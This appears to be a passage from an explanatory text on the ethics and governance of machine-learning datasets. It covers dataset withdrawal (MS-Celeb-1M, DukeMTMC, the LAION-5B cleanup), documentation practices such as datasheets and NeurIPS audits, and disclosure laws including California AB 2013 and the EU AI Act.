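A dataset can become unfair even if its images never change. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) dates from 2007 and is used to test whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person. Its creators emphasised its diversity, since earlier datasets mostly contained pictures taken in laboratories. In 2019, its website carried a disclaimer that LFW represented many demographic groups too poorly to show that a program was suitable for commercial use.

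Use of the dataset had changed in the meantime. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined old versions of the website, which lists the results of programs tested on LFW. Commercial systems produced only 3 of the 38 results added before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2010, the best program was right 84.5% of the time on the easiest version of the task, so few companies would have relied on it. By 2021 the best result was 99.9%, and the missing groups mattered much more because companies were advertising their scores.

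Categories also become outdated. WordNet, which supplied ImageNet's categories, dates from the 1980s. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues note in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022) that it includes "washwoman" and "chimneysweep" but not "smartphone". Not all of ImageNet's problems came from changing language, though. Its slurs stayed in place for about ten years, and Peng and colleagues think people would have found them offensive in 2009 as well. They suggest that by 2019 the public was paying more attention to datasets and researchers could more easily publish criticism of them.

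People can also keep using a dataset with ordinary errors after a corrected version is available. Researchers found that up to 10% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular image datasets, had duplicates in the training data, which lets a model score well by memorising. They published a corrected version, but Luccioni and colleagues report that others kept using the original.

### What withdrawal achieved for two face datasets

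The obvious response to a harmful dataset is to take it down, and Peng and colleagues studied what happened after two such withdrawals in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of faces from the web that included private individuals, and DukeMTMC was video recorded on Duke University's campus. The researchers searched for papers that cited either dataset or something derived from it, and read roughly a fifth of them.

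| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers sampled | 276 | 275 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Derivative datasets found | 8 | 7 |

If the samples are typical, researchers used the two datasets or their derivatives about 270 and 365 times, respectively, in papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals. These are probably underestimates, because Peng and colleagues kept finding derivatives that were not on their list. Some researchers may have finished their experiments before April 2019, though. The counts show that withdrawal did not stop the use of the data, but they don't show whether it reduced that use, because nobody knows how much there would have been otherwise.

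Much of the later use was through derivative datasets. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two derivatives still contained its images, and one of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, was far more popular than the original. MS-Celeb-1M was still available on file-sharing sites, along with five derivatives that contained its images.

A derivative can also create problems that the original didn't have. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and LFW, including models trained on the data. Seven added labels, some for race, gender or "attractiveness". Five were cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M with fewer wrongly labelled faces. Such cleaning would lower the share of any group whose labels contained more errors.

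Trained models are even harder to recall. Of 21 code repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 20 were still available. Microsoft's licence for the dataset allowed only non-commercial research, yet 18 of the 21 released their models under licences that permit commercial use. The dataset's licence had disappeared along with its website, so a new user could not easily learn about the restriction.

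Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", but the dataset's website gave no reason. Luccioni and colleagues compared six datasets that their creators had withdrawn wholly or in part, and found that three had disappeared without an explanation on their websites. Of the six, only Tiny Images had creators who publicly asked people to stop using it and delete their copies, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which derive from Tiny Images, remained in use.

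Luccioni and colleagues propose that a curator who withdraws a dataset publish a report with six parts:

- the reasons for the withdrawal and the risks to the people affected
- a plan for ending access, informing users and dealing with derivatives
- a way to appeal
- a timeline
- rules for who may still see the data afterwards
- a request that conferences check submitted papers for withdrawn datasets

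Luccioni and colleagues give the example of FaceFeels, a fictional collection of six million scraped faces for detecting emotions. The lab emails everyone who applied to download it and removes the dataset after 30 days. Users can appeal during those 30 days, and the lab answers within 15 days. It keeps one copy, which only researchers who study fairness or audit systems may use. Luccioni and colleagues also want every dataset to have a permanent identifier, and a major conference or professional body to keep a public list of withdrawn datasets.

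With the report, people could no longer excuse continued use by saying that the dataset's status was unclear. Luccioni and colleagues did not test whether it would reduce use, so its effect is uncertain. Scientists continue to cite retracted articles, although journals have far better systems for announcing retractions than datasets do. A 30-day notice period also gives people time to download a dataset before it disappears. For faces collected without consent, it would be safer to close access immediately and hear appeals afterwards.

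### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an example of a dataset that had to be withdrawn urgently. LAION assembled this list of about 5.8 billion image links and captions in 2022 from Common Crawl's snapshots of the web, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION had filtered the list for illegal material before releasing it.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the list still led to child sexual abuse material. Thiel, then of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had mainly compared fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, so he could search without looking at the pictures. LAION puts the number of links he identified at 1,008, or about one in 5.8 million. Fortune (2023) reported the Stanford group's concern that these images reinforce the abuse of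 real victims, some of whom appear repeatedly. That wrong doesn't depend on the images' share of the data or on whether they affect a model.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out, and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. It complains that it learned of the findings from journalists, although the researchers had known of them for weeks or months. If so, the links stayed available for longer than necessary.

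Over the following months, LAION compared its own fingerprints of the images with about 16 million from child protection organisations and with others from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit because many of these links were probably dead, but the limit applies only to images the organisations already knew about. LAION also removed links on a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch provided because they might reveal private information about children.

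On 30 August 2024, a little over eight months after the withdrawal, LAION released the cleaned dataset as Re-LAION-5B. Both of its versions leave out far more than the 2,236 links. One drops 65 million images whose captions contain suspicious words and that an automatic classifier scored as very likely to be unsafe. The stricter version drops 176 million, which removes most sexual content. LAION gives the new total as 5.53 billion. That is roughly 100 to 150 million fewer than even the stricter removal would leave, and LAION does not explain the difference. LAION did not publish each group's share of the dataset before and after the removals, so their effect on its composition is unknown.

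Anyone who still has the old list can delete every link that is missing from the new one. Because the removals include tens of millions of mostly harmless links, comparing the two lists does not give anyone a usable list of abuse images.

Nobody knows how many holders of old copies did this. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that an open dataset is hard to clean or stop when no central authority hosts the images. LAION took down the copies and derivatives it knew about and could reach, but not those on other people's disks.

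Cleaning the list also did not change models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing such models "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). PetaPixel adds that the company Runway had recently removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. That made the model harder to find, but people who had downloaded it could still use and share it. Regulators can go further when they know who has a model. Luccioni and colleagues describe a US settlement that required the photo app company Ever to delete its former users' pictures and the models it had trained on its users' pictures.

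### One name, several datasets

Once curators correct, clean and re-release a dataset, its name no longer identifies its contents. Two papers that report results on "LAION-5B" may have used different images. The same problem affects the tables of loan applicants, defendants and students that researchers use to compare methods for making models fairer.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, assembled 44 such tables in a corpus called FairGround, entering each variant of a dataset separately. Researchers may also prepare the same file differently. One team might delete every row with a missing value, which can change each group's share of the data, while another fills in the gaps.

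Simson and colleagues combined the datasets with different choices of sensitive attribute, such as age or sex, to get 136 test scenarios. They compared seven fairness methods and an ordinary model in each scenario, using five random splits of the data, for a total of 5,440 models. The ranking of the methods varied considerably between scenarios, and no method was consistently best. So if a method reduces unfairness in one paper but not in another, the reason may be the data and not the method. The experiment did not isolate the effect of switching between variants of one dataset, which may be much smaller than the effect of switching between unrelated datasets.

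FairGround's software makes the preparation steps explicit and repeatable. But for licensing reasons it downloads the raw data from the original sources, so the data could change or become unavailable.

### A maintenance procedure

The team with the age estimator could plan for upkeep before releasing anything. The plan would need a named owner, version numbers, a way to handle corrections and withdrawals, a rule for replacements, a record of users and an end date.

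The owner should be a person or an office with a budget, because a project's staff and grant may be gone within a few years. Hutchinson and colleagues recommend a written maintenance plan that also names who pays, who reports errors and who may contest the data. Lack of credit is a serious obstacle to this work. Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that their work was already undervalued, and that expecting long-term care might put people off creating datasets at all. LAION's re-release shows that an organisation with outside help can repair even a huge dataset, though the repair took more than eight months. A promise of upkeep is weaker evidence than a completed repair. *VisoGender* (2023), a benchmark for gender bias, promises a check of its links every six months and provides a program for doing so, which at least lets others run the check if its creators stop.

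Each version needs its own number, a list of changes and a permanent identifier such as a DOI, the code journals give to articles. Few curators do this. According to Luccioni and colleagues, only about 3% of computer vision datasets have a DOI. The problems caused by omitting an identifier are easier to document than the benefits of including one. Peng and colleagues could not work out which dataset a paper meant in 42 of the 446 citations they checked, and had trouble with about 50 more.

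People also need a way to report errors and withdraw their own pictures. Public Domain 12M, a dataset of 12.4 million images free of copyright, lets any user flag an image for any reason. Flagging hides the image at once, and the curators then review it and either restore or replace it. Meyer and colleagues looked for similar arrangements in eight other image datasets and found none for four of them and only narrow takedown rules for the rest. Their own system was new when they described it, so they had no results to report. Hiding images at once protects people, but opponents of gay rights, for example, could flag every picture of a gay couple, so the owner would have to watch for campaigns and review flags promptly. A form also doesn't help people who don't know they are in the dataset. The team's volunteers do know, and like FHIBE's participants, they could withdraw later.

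Replacements should preserve group shares as well as the total. In the invented case of the 10,000 links, the team would need 800 new images of group B and 800 of other people. B's images alone would cost about $24,000 at the roughly $30 per released image that FHIBE's vendors charged. If the team can't afford that, it could restore B's 20% share by cutting the other images from 7,200 to 4,800, but this would discard 2,400 usable images without adding any of B. Public Domain 12M chooses replacements from about 25 million spare images by their similarity to the lost one in content, size and other features. This method should roughly preserve the general mix, but it doesn't directly check group shares.

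Preventing losses is better than repairing them. Public Domain 12M stores the images themselves, which is possible because nobody holds copyright in them. But Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that digitised public domain material overrepresents Western cultures and older content, so a dataset of this kind is stable but unbalanced from the start. Collecting pictures from volunteers who have agreed to storage and sharing avoids both the losses and the imbalance, but costs more.

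To tell users about a correction, the owner has to know who they are. Citations are a poor guide. One curator in the study by Zhao and colleagues pointed out that a paper may cite a dataset only for its ideas. Companies, meanwhile, often publish nothing. Owners usually address this by making people register before downloading. Re-LAION-5B, for example, asks for users' affiliation and their agreement to its terms. Registration gives the owner a contact list, but it doesn't reveal who received a copy from a registered user. It also makes the dataset a little less open, which counts against fairness of release.

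On the end date, the owner must either withdraw the dataset or renew it after checking that its categories and contents still suit its uses. But creators have little reason to retire a popular benchmark, because it brings them citations. Luccioni and colleagues argue that withdrawing a dataset carefully may be better than maintaining it badly. There is no good evidence yet on whether fixed end dates work. For the age estimator, a review every two years seems reasonable because phone cameras change quickly.

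### Withdrawal and reproducible research

Withdrawing data makes it harder for other researchers to repeat a study or investigate a harmful model. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) severely criticizes LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, but argues against retraction. It calls closing a dataset after an audit "often a step backwards", because the underlying problems remain and researchers lose access. LAION also defends open datasets because outsiders can inspect them. Thiel's investigation supports this argument, since he could hardly have searched a company's secret training data in the same way.

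But openness also let copies spread beyond LAION's control. The argument for access is also much weaker for some kinds of data. No research purpose justifies leaving links to child abuse images public. A restricted copy of scraped faces, like the one in the FaceFeels example, would let auditors investigate existing models without letting anyone train new ones, but it would still contain pictures of people who never agreed to be in it.

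If a label is wrong or a category is outdated, the owner can keep the old version available with a clear warning, so that others can reproduce earlier results. But if a volunteer withdraws her consent, the owner should delete her photograph from every version, including the archived ones. A later team may then get an error rate of 6.1% where the original paper reported 6.0%. That small discrepancy is acceptable, and if removing a few people from the dataset changes a paper's main conclusion, the conclusion was not very reliable.

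## Documentation and law: what disclosure shows about how data was made

A finished dataset rarely shows how it was made, so outsiders have to rely on what its curators write down, either voluntarily or because a conference or a law requires it.

### What goes into a datasheet

The best-known format is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a description of its characteristics and recommended uses. They sorted their questions for dataset creators into seven groups:

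| Group | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the creators make the dataset, and who funded it? |
| Composition | How many examples are there? Which subpopulations does the dataset identify, and how large is each? |
| Collection process | Who collected the data, and what did they earn? Did the people in it consent, and can they withdraw? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the creators change or remove, and did they keep the raw data? |
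| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? |
| Distribution | Who can get the dataset, and under what licence? |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, and how will users hear about corrections? |

"Datasheets for Datasets" has seven groups of questions. Only one is about composition, and the others cover matters such as collection and maintenance. But the questions on labelling don't cover the annotators' backgrounds, their instructions or the rule for combining their answers, all of which can change the labels. The paper does mention a proposal to record annotators' native language or socioeconomic status for language data.

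Gebru and colleagues meant the questions to influence the work as well as describe it. They advised dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and to answer each group at the relevant stage. They opposed automating the process because it would let creators fill in the form without reflecting on their work. They also tested the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers distributed them among the other sections.

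Even a careful answer may record a decision without the reason for it. Suppose the team with the age estimator writes this entry:

> Three annotators guessed each person's age, and we used the median guess. Of the 10,000 photographs, we removed the 400 on which the guesses differed by more than ten years.

Another team could repeat the procedure from this description. A fuller entry would continue:

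> We considered passport ages, but they would have cost $2 more per person. We also considered paying for two more guesses on each disputed photograph. That would have cost about $200, but we had a deadline.

A reader can now argue that discarding 400 faces to save $200 was a poor choice and that passport age was the better target. A few datasheet questions call for reasons, such as why a sample isn't representative, but none covers the alternatives the creators rejected.

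### How well curators document their work

In *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) at the University of Toronto graded the documentation of datasets from the NeurIPS conference, which has had a separate track for datasets since 2021. They started with 25 datasets and a rubric of 19 elements, including purpose, consent, annotation and ease of access. Three people graded each dataset. They disagreed on 32% of the grades at first, and on 7% after several rounds of revising the rubric.

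This first study was mainly a test of the rubric, but it also examined the datasheets and checklists that came with the datasets. Six of the 25 had none. Some of the others had answers that were hard to use:

- To the question whether they would update their dataset, the creators of a collection of programming puzzles replied, in full, "GitHub".
- The creators of a set of low-light photographs dropped the standard question about unsuitable uses.
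- The authors of a video dataset ticked a box to say that their paper discussed negative social impacts, which it did not.

In one of the better examples, the creators of a brain-imaging dataset admitted that it had no permanent identifier and said they were looking for a way to get one.

The pass rates come from a follow-up by Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (2024), which applied a revised rubric of 18 elements to 30 more datasets:

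| Element | Grades that met the minimum standard |
|---|---|
| Purpose, suitability and reliability | 100% |
| Collection, processing and annotation | 93% |
| Reflection on the creators' own perspective | 0% |
| Environmental footprint | 0% |

The 93% is higher than complaints that nobody documents practices might suggest, but the minimum standard is modest. The rubric also has a "standard of excellence", on which only one of the 18 elements got full marks in more than half of the grades. Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024) found in *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* that ambiguous accounts of filtering and curation often left it unclear where a dataset's contents came from.

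The zero for perspective is partly due to the rubric, under which a paper failed unless it had a dedicated statement of how the authors' position might have shaped the data. A team could explain every contested decision and still fail. A remark by Muller and colleagues, quoted in the follow-up, is more relevant: "Measurement plans tend to record conclusions, not rationales".

Newer figures are mostly about format. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers in the 2025 NeurIPS track (86%) had a description in Croissant, a format that software can read. Among the 425 papers with a public link to a dataset, 423 had one. On Hugging Face, where anyone can upload data, *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) found that only 10.2% of 554,300 datasets stated their languages. Many of those datasets contain no language, so the true gap is smaller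 than that figure suggests.

A Croissant file makes a dataset easier to find and load, but hosting sites can generate one automatically. Gebru and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of shortcut. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) similarly criticises the conference's policies for still mainly emphasising descriptive metadata.

### What the law requires

California's AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems, which produce text, images, video or audio, if Californians can use them and the developer released or substantially changed them in 2022 or later. Developers must post a summary of their training data on their websites, including data used for testing and fine-tuning. The full text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, lists twelve items, which the right-hand column below sorts by main subject.

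| | Item | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources or owners of the datasets | Practice |
| 2 | How the datasets further the system's purpose | Reason |
| 3 | Number of data points, in general ranges | Composition |
| 4 | Types of labels, or general characteristics of unlabelled data | Composition |
| 5 | Whether there is material under copyright, trademark or patent | Composition |
| 6 | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Practice |
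| 7 | Whether there is personal information | Composition |
| 8 | Whether there is aggregate consumer information | Composition |
| 9 | Any cleaning, processing or modification, and its purpose | Practice and reason |
| 10 | Period of collection | Practice |
| 11 | Dates of first use | Practice |
| 12 | Use of synthetic data (the reason is optional) | Practice |

The law covers practices at least as much as composition, but very little of it is about fairness. A developer must disclose whether the data includes personal information, but not whether the people it describes consented. Developers also don't have to disclose each group's share of the data, who the annotators were or what they earned, so a data vendor can continue to keep pay secret. The law doesn't apply to the age estimator or to the gender classifiers in *Gender Shades*, because they are not generative.

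Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The summary mostly covers the data's composition and sources.

Article 10 covers practices in much more detail, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it requires suitable governance of the data, including design choices, collection, the original purpose of any personal data, annotation, cleaning and updating. Providers must also state what they assume the data measures, look for possible biases and identify gaps. This could reveal assumptions like the one behind the spending target in the US health programme. Article 10 does not set wages for data workers. On composition, it requires data that is relevant, sufficiently representative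 and as free of errors as possible.

These duties don't apply yet. Article 10 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the regulation also extends the legal basis for processing certain data to detect bias. This change could help with fairness before the delayed rules start.

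The European rules also require providers to give regulators more detail than the public. The Article 53 summary is public but general. The technical file for a high-risk system must describe how the provider selected and labelled the data and give the reasons for the system's main design choices, but the provider keeps this file for regulators and does not have to publish it.

### Knowing what without knowing why

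Will Orr, one of the two researchers behind the earlier study of 18 curators, thinks such laws aim at the wrong thing. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that knowing what a dataset contains gives little insight into why curators chose that content or how anyone could contest it. Curators make decisions piecemeal and often improvise, but the documentation presents an orderly account, so readers cannot see that the team could have decided otherwise.

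Orr's main example is OpenAI's disclosure under AB 2013, which he says lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and data from users. Readers can learn from this list that customers may be data subjects and that people labelled some of the data, so questions about annotators' pay and instructions apply to OpenAI. But they can't learn from such a list whether filters removed African American Language, how much of the text is in Chichewa, or who decided what counted as a good answer. Orr adds that readers can't use the statements to compare how different companies' data might affect particular populations. This is a serious failing, since one stated aim of the law was to let consumers compare systems, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025).

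The text of the law fits Orr's argument less well than the statements do. Half of the twelve items mainly concern practices, and items 2 and 9 require developers to give a purpose, so some of the vagueness comes from how companies answer rather than from what the legislature asked. But the law requires only a "high-level summary". A developer may well comply by writing "we filtered the text to improve its quality", which names a step and a purpose but doesn't reveal the threshold, the examples of good text or the options the developer rejected. A disclosure can be just as vague about crawling. Orr points out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers and that outsiders don't know how these choose pages.

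Legislators could require more disclosure. *TEDI* (2025), a set of indicators for comparing documentation, already has separate items for the specific purpose of collecting data and the justification for doing so.

But reasons would not be enough either. Neither of the invented entries above records whose photographs the team removed. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs showed dark-skinned people, and that 160 of the 400 removed photographs did. Then the rule removed 8% of the photographs of dark-skinned people and 3% of the others. For a customer at the till, that comparison matters more than the team's deadline, and the team could publish it without giving any reasons. Reasons matter more when there is no right answer to measure against, as with the choice of categories. They are also easy to invent afterwards, so an entry written in the week of the decision is better evidence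 than one written in the week of the release.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California on 29 December 2025 to block the law. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, and argued that training datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public. According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, xAI also claims that the law compels speech and is unconstitutionally vague.

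The trade-secret argument has some force. A company may spend a lot of money finding out which sources and filters produce a good model, and a competitor who could read those details would get the result for free. Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* notes that the law has no explicit exemption for trade secrets, although it doesn't override existing protections for them either. But the law accepts ranges and general descriptions, and the disclosures so far contain little that a competitor could copy.

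In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on 18 November. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

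These objections are stronger against some of the disclosures a fairness advocate might want than against others. A competitor would probably gain very little from learning what annotators earned or what share of each dialect a filter removed. Exact sources and thresholds would help a competitor more, but an auditor or a regulator could examine those in confidence. Orr's demand for reasons could face a stronger compelled-speech objection than the present list does, because US courts tend to accept laws that make businesses state plain facts more readily than laws that make them explain their judgements.

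### Whether disclosure changes practice

The most direct evidence is about users of datasets. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an experiment by Boyd, published in 2021, in which 23 engineers thought aloud while working with a deliberately problematic dataset. The 11 who had a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. This supports one of the purposes of datasheets, but the sample is small, and engineers who notice a problem may not fix it.

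The evidence on creators comes only from comparisons. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 papers from the NeurIPS track, which encourages authors to document their data, with papers from scientific data journals. Social concerns appeared in 58% of the NeurIPS papers and 12% of the journal papers, and limits on how far the data generalises appeared in 65% and 8%. The request for documentation may explain part of the difference, but the two kinds of venue also publish different data, and some data, such as rock samples, raises few social concerns.

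The trend within NeurIPS is less encouraging. Its requirements became stricter between 2021 and 2023, yet in the follow-up by Bhardwaj and colleagues the median share of elements that a dataset passed fell from 78% to 67% and then to 61%. The share with a datasheet or similar document fell from 80% to 50%. The follow-up covered only ten datasets from each year, so this second drop was from eight datasets to five and could easily be chance. The researchers conclude only that they found no sign of improvement.

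These studies all measure what people write or notice. None shows that a curator who had to fill in a form paid annotators more, chose better categories or kept more of a minority's text. Some plausibly would, since a team that has to publish its annotators' wages has a reason to pay them decently. The evidence on the laws is weaker still. Orr cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores AI companies on openness, which found training data to be among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. But that finding dates from December 2025, a month before AB 2013 took effect.

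Article 10 would allow a better test, because it regulates the practices and not just their description. Researchers could compare how providers collect and annotate data before and after December 2027. They would need access to the technical files, but the Act gives that access to regulators.
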